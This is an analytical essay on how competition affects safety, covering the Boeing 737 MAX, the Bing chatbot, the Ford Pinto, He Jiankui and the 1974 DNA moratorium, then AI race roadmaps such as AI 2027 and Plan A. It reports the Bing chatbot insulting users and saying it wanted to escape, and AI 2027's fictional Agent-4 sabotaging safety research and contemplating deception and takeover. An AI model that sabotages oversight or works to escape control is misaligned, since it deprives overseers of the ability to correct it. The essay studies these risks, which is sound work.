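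In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus began offering its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told staff he didn't think it would put new engines on the old 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

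Competition clearly changed Boeing's plan, since the company had described the opposite plan seven months earlier. The danger came from how Boeing carried out the new plan, not from the decision to put new engines on an existing design, which Airbus had also made.

The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because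 presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

Boeing and the FAA had several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds. | Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents. The committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots. |
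| 2015 | A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS still relying on one sensor. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. | A colleague replied that he didn't think so. |
| June 2018 | A factory supervisor wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. | Boeing continued to increase production. |
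| December 2018, after the first crash | The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. | The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. |

In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The first crash was a warning shot that the FAA had the power to act on, but it grounded the plane only three days after the second crash, which killed 157 more people. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it by then.

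The case illustrates three links in the chain from competition to harm. A company under pressure took fewer precautions, it put its product into use, and the product was unsafe. Because the harm did not spread to its competitors, Boeing had a strong selfish reason to be careful. But this was not enough, partly because the people in charge did not know how dangerous the system was. The project's chief engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he had not known then that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to react.

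Regulation also failed to restrain Boeing, although Grey and Segerie cite regulation as a reason drug companies rarely race to the bottom on safety. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

Competition may not have been the main cause of the carelessness. Some current and former employees blame a change of culture after Boeing merged with another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, over four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Managers this keen to please shareholders might have cut tests and training even without a rival, though they would have had less reason to hurry.

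### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's main rival was Google. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". They also quote an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

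Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft had been testing an earlier version in India since late 2020. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about insults from Sydney, including the words in the article's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what other users saw after the launch.

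OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to move more slowly and train the model more, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*. But OpenAI had itself added to the pressure by launching ChatGPT while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* reports that Microsoft hurried partly because some of its executives had misgivings about the timing of that launch.

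Nadella defended the launch by saying that Microsoft had built a "safety harness" first but could not find every problem in a laboratory. This is a reasonable argument for a chatbot. Microsoft released it to a limited number of users, saw what went wrong, and capped the length of conversations within weeks. The complaint from India weakens the defence, because at least one user had apparently encountered the problem before the launch. Releasing a system to learn from its failures also depends on those failures being small. Sydney unsettled people and embarrassed Microsoft, but the company could change or withdraw it at any time.

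The case illustrates how competition can hurry a decision to deploy, but it provides little evidence about serious harm. It may also illustrate how one company's haste can lead another to rush. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Mollman quotes, accused Microsoft of forcing Google to abandon its caution. That is an opinion, and testing it would require evidence of what Google would have done without pressure from Microsoft.

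### The Ford Pinto

Hendrycks and colleagues give the usual account of the Ford Pinto. In the 1960s Ford was losing sales to imported cars, so it planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's fuel tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. People died in the resulting fires, and a jury held Ford liable.

In popular versions of the story, Ford also calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than fixing the tank. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The calculation was part of Ford's argument to a regulator about a proposed rule, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers for American cars in general. Other small cars had their tanks in a similar position, and the Pinto's overall death rate was not unusual for a small car, though its record in rear-end fires was worse than average. Ford still sold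 a car with a known weakness, but the dispute makes the Pinto poor evidence that competition produced an exceptionally deadly car. None of the sources discussed here measures how much the short schedule contributed.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

News broke in November 2018 that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had edited the genes of two embryos, since born as twin girls. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) reconstructs how it happened. The fathers in the trial had HIV, and the edit was meant to make their children resistant to it. There was no pressing medical need, because doctors could already remove the virus from sperm before fertilisation. One of the twins did not receive the edit in both copies of the gene, so it would not have protected her.

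Science mentions no rival who was about to do the same, so this was not a race like Boeing's. The pressure seems to have come from ambition. The application for ethical approval predicted a great achievement and compared it with the Nobel-winning invention of in vitro fertilisation. A Chinese investigation later blamed "personal fame and gain".

According to Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's former publicist, about sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before the public did. Ferrell later worked part-time for He Jiankui's wife and had some reason to stress how many others knew. The geneticist George Church, who was not one of the sixty, said that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'".

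Several of these people objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong, and then assumed he had changed He Jiankui's mind. By then the team had tried to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo and failed. In April He Jiankui told several people that a woman was pregnant. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company. Others were more encouraging, and one had offered to introduce He Jiankui to investors.

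If each of the sixty had independently had a 5 percent chance of making the plan public, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 95 percent. Instead, a journalist broke the story after finding the trial's description in an online registry. Some of the sixty learned of the plan late or only suspected it, but their silence probably also had shared causes. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that some cited uncertainty about He Jiankui's intentions. Choi and Marchione describe scientists debating whether and how to raise an alarm about troubling research, which suggests that the procedure for doing so was unclear.

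He Jiankui's public statements gave false reassurance. At a meeting in California in early 2017, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, he applied for ethical approval for his own trial. That summer, with the trial under way, he urged colleagues to proceed slowly because a single failure might "kill the entire field". He evidently understood that a failure would also harm others in the field. Public warnings are therefore weak evidence that someone with a private project will show restraint.

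The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reported that the Chinese government ordered He Jiankui's gene-editing work to stop on 29 November 2018, days after the news broke. He lost his university post, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in jail, according to The Scientist. China also tightened its rules on research with human embryos. These measures may deter others, but they came after the twins were born and when a third edited baby was already on the way.

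As in the unilateralist's curse, a single actor went ahead with an experiment that most of those who knew about it and later spoke about it thought unwise. The direct harm was limited to a few children, although they could pass the edited genes to their descendants.

### A moratorium that held

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to warn that the virus might get into bacteria that live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg then consulted more of his colleagues.

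In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines, ending a moratorium of about seven months.

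These scientists were rivals too. Fredrickson describes young molecular biologists as highly competitive and more anxious about keeping their lead than about handling germs safely. Yet competition did not lead them to go ahead, so the case is a counterexample to the idea that competitors cannot hold back.

Several conditions helped:

- The warning came from the researchers who had the most to gain from continuing. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thinks this won the public's trust.
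- The field was small, largely governed itself and depended on public money, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked both reputation and funding.
- The request covered only some experiments, and the planned conference gave scientists a reason to expect that the wait would be short.
- Scientists acted before a permanent opposition had formed, and almost everyone involved wanted the research to continue eventually.

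Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes, in which people have more money at stake and disagree about basic values. AI companies meet his first condition, since some of their leaders have publicly warned about their own technology, but they have far more money at stake than university biologists did in 1974.

The claim that every scientist complied is also somewhat uncertain, because it means only that nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. He Jiankui hid his trial from the public for well over a year, and a laboratory in 1974 might have hidden a few experiments for seven months. But it would have gained little, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach.

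The two biological cases suggest that a clear rule helps. The 1974 letter named the experiments that scientists should not do. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials of heritable gene editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui told the organisers of a summit that he had met all of them. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut thinks the committee contributed to the experiment by not drawing a clearer line. Alta Charo, a member of the committee, doubts that a ban would have stopped He Jiankui. Both may be right. Even if a ban had not deterred him, people who knew about the trial would have found it easier to report that he had broken a ban than that his claim to have met vague criteria was unconvincing.

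The hazards that scientists feared in 1974 never appeared. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without incident. The moratorium is therefore evidence that competitors can hold back, but not that doing so prevented a disaster.

### How much weight these cases can bear

Most known cases of reckless haste are disasters, because rushed projects that end well are rarely investigated. A list of disasters is therefore not enough to determine whether haste raises the risk. Suppose that 15 product launches ended in disaster and that 10 of those were rushed. If companies made 1,000 rushed launches and 1,000 unhurried ones, haste doubled the risk, from 0.5 to 1 percent. If they made 2,000 rushed launches and 1,000 unhurried ones, the risk was 0.5 percent either way.

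Warnings pose a similar problem, because investigators who search 600,000 pages after a crash will probably find employees who were worried about something. To learn how informative Boeing's warnings were, investigators would need to search the records of a comparable aircraft that never crashed. If that aircraft's engineers had raised as many alarms, a manager could not have identified the dangerous project by counting alarms. The simulator test would still be informative, because it produced a reaction time that Boeing could compare with the FAA's four seconds.

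Cases of successful caution are harder to find because a company that delays a product to repair a fault may never tell anyone, and even its own managers may not know whether the fault would have killed people. The 1974 moratorium is well known because its organisers published their request and invited journalists to the conference. A fair sample would include many less publicised delays and would probably make competition look less dangerous.

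Hendrycks and colleagues use the Pinto, the 737 MAX and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, to argue that competition leads companies to neglect safety. They say they simplified their overview for a wide audience. The Bhopal leak killed thousands, after the company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. This was a failure to spend money on safety at an existing plant and had little to do with being first to deploy something new.

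The examples support the modest claim that commercial pressure can lead a large, experienced company to ignore warnings, even when a regulator is watching. The 737 MAX case alone nearly establishes this. But Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that competition is likely to make even companies that want to be careful less so. Their three industrial disasters don't support this conclusion, because each concerns the conduct of one company. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence that Airbus, or Ford's foreign competitors, became less careful in response. Better evidence comes from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tended to follow a rival's unsafe choice, and from the policies in which AI developers make their own precautions depend on those of others.

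These cases are least informative about a catastrophe that harms every competitor, because in each of them people could still intervene after the first harm. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations, and China stopped the gene-editing trial. Even with the whole fleet grounded, Boeing had not returned the plane to service 18 months later. A developer that had lost control of an AGI might have no way to stop it while looking for the fault.

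## Roadmaps and scenarios of the race

A roadmap is a diagram or narrative of possible sequences of situations, decisions and outcomes. Anyone preparing for an AGI accident has to work out in advance who might make which decisions and what could follow, because there are no records of such an accident to study. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes, for example, could read what Boeing's engineers had written beforehand.

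### Two ways of drawing a race

The six participants in the Prague workshop of May 2017 worked with diagrams, and Afanasjeva and colleagues describe two ways of making them.

A timeline diagram shows a single course of events from top to bottom, with arrows representing time between one state of affairs and the next. The designers surround each state with the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most, using a different shape and colour for each kind. The Prague example covers the years before anyone builds AGI. This kind of diagram shows who matters at each stage, but not what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

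A decision diagram is a branching chart in which each node is a state and each link is a decision by a main actor, such as a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI, which founded the institute, drew the published example before the workshop. It starts with an imaginary company, C1, developing the first AGI, and its outcomes are coloured green, orange or red. This method suits the study of rogue actors better because the designer has to name who makes each decision and what else they could have done. However, the links have no probabilities, so readers cannot tell a likely branch from a far-fetched one.

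The group soon found that a roadmap with near-term milestones looks very different from a long-term one. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities instead of choosing between the two, for example a 25 percent chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75 percent chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. If the chances are spread evenly within each period, AGI has a 1.7 percent chance of arriving in any one of the first 15 years and a 0.2 percent chance in any later year. Planners with these beliefs would prepare for the near future first, even though they think AGI is probably far off.

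They also recommended drawing the same race from several actors' viewpoints, which can reveal new risks. The C1 diagram shows only the leader's viewpoint. A version for the runner-up would have to show what the runner-up knows about C1's tests and why it might skip its own tests.

The group also wanted an incentive strong enough to influence even unknown actors. One idea was an "AI safety helpline" that would advise anyone for free, without asking who they were or what they were building. This could help a small developer that is careless out of ignorance. But a developer that doesn't want advice would not call, and because callers stay anonymous, the helpline could not warn anyone about a dangerous project.

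### Three futures for company C1

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) sets out three scenarios for C1.

In the most dangerous scenario, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing. C1 becomes anxious, deploys the system before assuring its safety, and loses control. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for its developers, the result is either doomsday or a divided world in which some people merge with the AGI and others are left out. If it improves more slowly, there may be time to regain control. The affected groups respond to the disruption by forming a safety consortium that includes C1. The careless actor is the leader, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which GoodAI cites.

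In another scenario, developers do a lot of safety work but keep most of their research private. They may start to cooperate on minor safety problems and eventually form a worldwide organisation, "United AI", to develop AGI jointly. If they stay secretive, C1 may keep a monopoly, or several AGIs may appear at about the same time because of a leak, a close race or a gift. Several AGIs could fight for control or settle into a balance like the one after the Second World War. A monopolist could conquer the world, share its wealth or keep it. GoodAI also includes several deliberately extreme possibilities, such as the monopolist leaving Earth to explore the universe without anyone noticing.

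In the mildest scenario, narrow AI, which does particular tasks, gradually develops into AGI. Companies that sell narrow AI form a safety consortium and learn to trust each other before the stakes rise. GoodAI notes that the consortium might not include actors who pursue only AGI. These are the actors whose precautions the members would most need to know about.

GoodAI concluded that collaboration and some sort of safety consortium are among the keys to avoiding disaster. That may be true, but the diagram is weak evidence for it, because the people who drew it also decided what the consortium would achieve. The diagram also includes a good outcome without a consortium, in which C1 keeps its monopoly and shares the gains. The exercise was more useful for showing that every step toward cooperation depends on someone wanting to cooperate. GoodAI admitted that finding the right incentive at each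 of these points remained one of the biggest challenges.

### The prize round

Before it published these scenarios, GoodAI had asked the public for solutions through a contest. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership describe a workshop held in Tokyo in October 2017 to prepare it. Some participants doubted that anyone should try to avoid the race, because they thought competition makes people focus and brings out the best solutions. The organisers decided to speak of managing the race instead. The participants also wanted a world in which it is acceptable to come second, and asked how anyone could guarantee safety if unknown actors refuse to cooperate. They left that question for the contestants.

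The contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. According to GoodAI, 194 people or teams from 41 countries registered and submitted 59 entries. Five judges scored the shortlisted entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Three entries won $3,000 each and three won $2,000 each, for a total of $15,000.

GoodAI's *Round results* lists the winning entries. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified proposed global solutions to AI safety, and Ehrik Aldana wrote a theory of when countries would coordinate. Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Gordon Worley proposed an organisation through which developers would regulate themselves, and argued in *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018) that it might shift their incentives towards safety. A guild or a self-regulating body can discipline its members, as the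 small community of molecular biologists did in 1974, but it has much less power over a developer that never joins.

None of the five criteria covered what would happen if somebody broke the rules. The acceptance criterion included how likely actors were to pledge their support publicly, but He Jiankui's warnings about gene editing show that public statements can be a poor guide to what someone will do. A plan that everyone would sign but one developer would ignore could still have scored well. Marek Rosa, GoodAI's chief executive, seems to have recognized the problem. In *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018), he called the round a first stage meant to gather diverse ideas and said future work would test how robust the solutions were.

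### A leader with a two-month lead

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much more detailed roadmap. Its writers worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its best systems to speed up its own research and keeps them in-house. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't know about them, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models before deployment but counted only external release as deployment. By August 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent, which has been running a stolen OpenBrain model, is two months behind.

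In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add noise to its internal workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Internal probes also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover in situations that give it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could hand the lead to China. The chief executive proposes more monitoring and safety training so work can continue at almost full speed.

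The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The replacement system speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint pause in December 2027 but reach no agreement. In the "race" ending, the committee does not slow down.

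OpenBrain has a safety team, government overseers and a written specification of how its systems should behave. It becomes dangerous by internally using a system that some of its staff want to switch off. GoodAI's diagram shows only that C1 becomes anxious, while *AI 2027* describes the meeting where the worried decision-makers choose what to do, the evidence they have, and how it compares with a two-month lead. If two people had voted differently, the outcome would have changed. Readers can ask what stronger evidence would have settled the matter and whether OpenBrain could have collected it earlier.

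### Plans that expect someone to cheat

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040. Axios reported in July that the six people behind the plan want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" and want companies to be open about everything except their models' weights.

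Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to both scenarios, explains how the plan deals with cheating. Each government assumes that the other will break the agreement if it can. Together they take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' electricity use, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. They then raise a common limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on safety.

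The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a government hid the other 1.5 percent and trained the most dangerous military AI it could, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *AI 2027*, more simply, a hidden cluster with 5 percent of the former computing power does research about 5 percent as fast. If research speed scales this way, 1.5 percent of the chips would take 67 years to do one year's work. A planner should allow for much less time, since a cheating government could build on the research that everyone else publishes.

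The hidden chips therefore limit how long the plan can work, and so does better technology. If chips and algorithms improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspections will no longer work, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. The hacker whom Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy imagined in 2018 will then become a realistic danger.

Chip counts are also open to interpretation. Someone has to judge whether a missing shipment is a clerical error or the start of a secret project, and that person's government may not want to accept the conclusion.

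In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter wanted laws against spreading new AI research, because an efficient enough algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. Someone replied, agreeing that this would have some benefits but saying it would also make it harder for the public to judge claims about safety. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors were in every laboratory, both governments would learn of such an algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. The participants did not settle how an agreement could survive that.

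The plan has another gap, this one deliberate. In its story, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The story therefore covers possible cheating by China much more thoroughly than possible cheating by an American president or company. A commenter on the announcement also thought it strange that the government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how drastic American politics can be.

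Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026). It would limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and verify their use. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, which directly addresses the cheat who needs only a few chips.

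Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if it began today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They admit the political will does not exist. The November 2025 version of their paper lists other drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets.

The two proposals expose honest countries to cheats in different ways. Under Plan A, the honest countries' AI keeps improving, so a small secret project has trouble catching up. Under a long halt, only the secret project advances, and even slow progress could eventually put it ahead. But a halt also leaves fewer powerful systems and less new research for a cheat to steal. Which proposal is safer depends mainly on whether inspectors can find small projects, and neither group can demonstrate that they can before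 inspections start.

### How earlier scenarios have fared

A roadmap with dates and numbers has an advantage over a vague warning because it can be tested and shown to be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its forecasts with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that speed, 12 months of the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

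Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The overall pace also depends on the method of averaging. The median of the individual predictions gives a pace of 84 percent, but the project preferred the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. The project assessed its own predictions, though it did so publicly and listed its misses.

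The project's most important error about the danger of a rushed deployment was its estimate of the gap between competitors. It had imagined American rivals three to nine months behind the leader, but by early 2026 it put the gap at zero to two months. One reader objected that the project never named the leader, and doubted that any company was ahead in everything. The project has since published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are one month behind. If the leader in that scenario spends three months on its tests, both rivals will have working systems two months before it finishes.

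*AI 2027* was more accurate about China. It put the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, and researchers measured lags of mostly three to seven months for Chinese open-weight models in 2026. In the scenario, the public learns in October 2027 that the leader's internal system may be out of control. Press reports of models that were hard to contain appeared eleven months earlier, but they did not describe a system plotting against its makers.

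The assumptions that Rosa and colleagues recorded in Tokyo are old enough to check as well.

| What the Tokyo workshop assumed in 2017 | The alternative it listed | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely recognised "winner takes all" race to self-improving AGI begins in perhaps 15 years | The race stays incremental | Company insiders and ministers spoke openly of a race after nine years. Short leads leave it unclear whether the winner would take all. |
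| AGI needs a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure | Small groups succeed with a few key insights, or by adding to the work of bigger groups | Large companies lead. Small groups can build on the models that some of them publish. |
| Talented researchers are the main limit | Money, computing power or government involvement also limit progress | Computing power is a serious limit even for OpenAI, which stopped taking some new subscribers for lack of it. |
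| Self-improvement brings steady or diminishing returns | Beyond some point it accelerates | METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed fits acceleration, but does not show that it will continue. |

The workshop deserves credit for writing down alternatives, but listing both "large project" and "small group" makes its predictions hard to prove wrong, because one of the two will be right.

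*Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard rated three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. Anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how many groups can now run a powerful model, and so how many could become rogue actors.

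The best-known successful scenario is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario in which he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, broad American controls on chip exports, and models that reason in written steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that OpenAI hired him a year later. His predictions are impressive, but readers know about this scenario largely because it came true. A fair test of the method would count every AI scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

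Kokotajlo's group has also changed its mind about timing. In December 2025, its new forecasting model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the model used for *AI 2027* had. An update in August 2026 moved the dates slightly earlier. On 10 November, the project announced that the intelligence explosion, a burst of progress as AI improves itself, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress from the start, noted that the *AI 2027* forecasters moved gradually towards its position during 2025 and quickly back in early 2026.

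Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a government that stopped preparing in December 2025 because the danger seemed to have receded would have lost most of a year. The Prague group had worried about this kind of miscalculation. The remedy is to prepare for a range of dates instead of following the most recent forecast.

### What a roadmap is evidence of

A roadmap is evidence that its designers could find a path from the present to some outcome without an obvious contradiction. This is useful when others believe no such path exists. *AI 2027*, for example, describes how a company with a safety team could deploy an unsafe AGI. Writing down the steps also exposes missing ones, and the AI Futures Project says the work made it notice questions and connections it had overlooked.

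The fact that a scenario is possible is no evidence that it will happen, and a long scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. The title *AI 2027* misled some readers. Its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought it would probably arrive after 2027.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but often more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons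 for a break. A novel-length account of a race, with named companies and a 6–4 vote, could easily have the same effect.

Scenario planners usually say they write several stories so that nobody believes in just one. This helps with overconfidence, but it can also lead people to see too many outcomes as likely. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for a country's future, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The most open-minded experts were the most affected. People who use roadmaps should therefore assign a probability to each branch and make sure the total is 100 percent, even if all the probabilities are guesses.

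None of this shows that roadmaps lead to better decisions about AI. A company or government could use a roadmap well without believing its story, because a prepared response to a close rival is useful whoever the rival turns out to be. It could also feel prepared because it has a roadmap, but never use it. Researchers could do a simple experiment in which some teams in a crisis exercise get a roadmap beforehand and others get only a list of facts, then compare how soon each team notices that a rival has cut its tests.

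### Could race stories encourage racing?

A story about a close race might persuade people to race. In RAND's exercises, participants who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice, and *AI 2027* describes small leads as critical. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not pause, which resembles an argument that some OpenBrain executives make in the scenario. The resemblance is not evidence that he got the argument from a scenario, since politicians argued this way about missiles long before anyone wrote about AGI.

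The AI Futures Project says *AI 2027* is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, and that it considers the slowdown a better choice than the race. The disclaimer may have little influence on a reader who has just followed two years of spying and failed diplomacy. In the story, China's approaches about a treaty fail in the summer of 2027, as do the December talks. A reader could reasonably conclude that rivals will not hold back. In the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, that belief is enough to make racing the better choice.

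The Tokyo participants worried instead that alarming media stories would lead to excessive regulation, and that developers would then ignore the rules, as drinkers did under Prohibition. They still chose to discuss the race publicly, reasoning that silence would achieve nothing if the race was already happening.

That is a good reply, and it is stronger today, when the companies themselves talk about the race. The competitors already know the danger, so hiding it would mostly keep it from the people who might demand restraint. Plan A is an even better answer, because it describes a race in which both sides hold back and explains why each would. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. An experiment like the two-pound race could help to answer the open question of whether such a story calms a race. Some players would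 first read a story in which a rival cheats, others would read one in which both companies wait, and the researchers would compare how many unsafe choices each group made.

### An illustration: a rival three months behind

The branch below uses invented numbers for illustration. A leading company has a working AGI with a serious fault, and the company's written plan is to test the system for five months. A rival is three months behind and will build a system with the same fault. A deployment counts as unsafe if the company has not finished its tests.

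| Situation | Decision | Signal | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Month 0: the leader learns that the rival is three months behind | The leader keeps its test plan (60%, go to B) or cuts it to two months (40%, go to C) | The company brings its launch forward or removes tests from the plan | An outside auditor compares the new plan with the one filed before the rival got close, and the company must publish its reasons |
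| **B.** Month 3: the rival's system works, and the leader is still testing | The rival starts its own five months of tests (70%, go to D) or deploys at once (30%, unsafe) | The rival lets the system change its research code before it has any test results | The leader tells the rival about the fault and how to find it, and a regulator demands results within days |
| **C.** Month 2: the leader's shortened tests find the fault | The leader returns to the full plan (50%, go to B) or deploys anyway (50%, unsafe) | More staff get access to the system while the fault report is still open | A standing rule limits what the system may do until the repair passes a test |
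| **D.** Month 5: the leader deploys a repaired system, and the rival has three months of tests left | The rival finishes its tests (80%, restraint) or stops and deploys (20%, unsafe) | The rival announces an earlier launch | An earlier agreement guarantees the runner-up a share of the market, so that waiting costs it less |

The leader deploys unsafely in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of cases. Otherwise events reach B, where the rival deploys at once in 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent, of all cases. In the remaining 56 percent, events reach D, and the rival abandons its tests in a fifth of those, or 11 percent of all cases. Together, these give a 55 percent risk of unsafe deployment.

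In the most likely single path, which has a probability of 34 percent, the leader keeps its plan, the rival starts and finishes its tests, and the race ends well. A planner who prepared only for this path would expect restraint, although an unsafe deployment is more likely overall.

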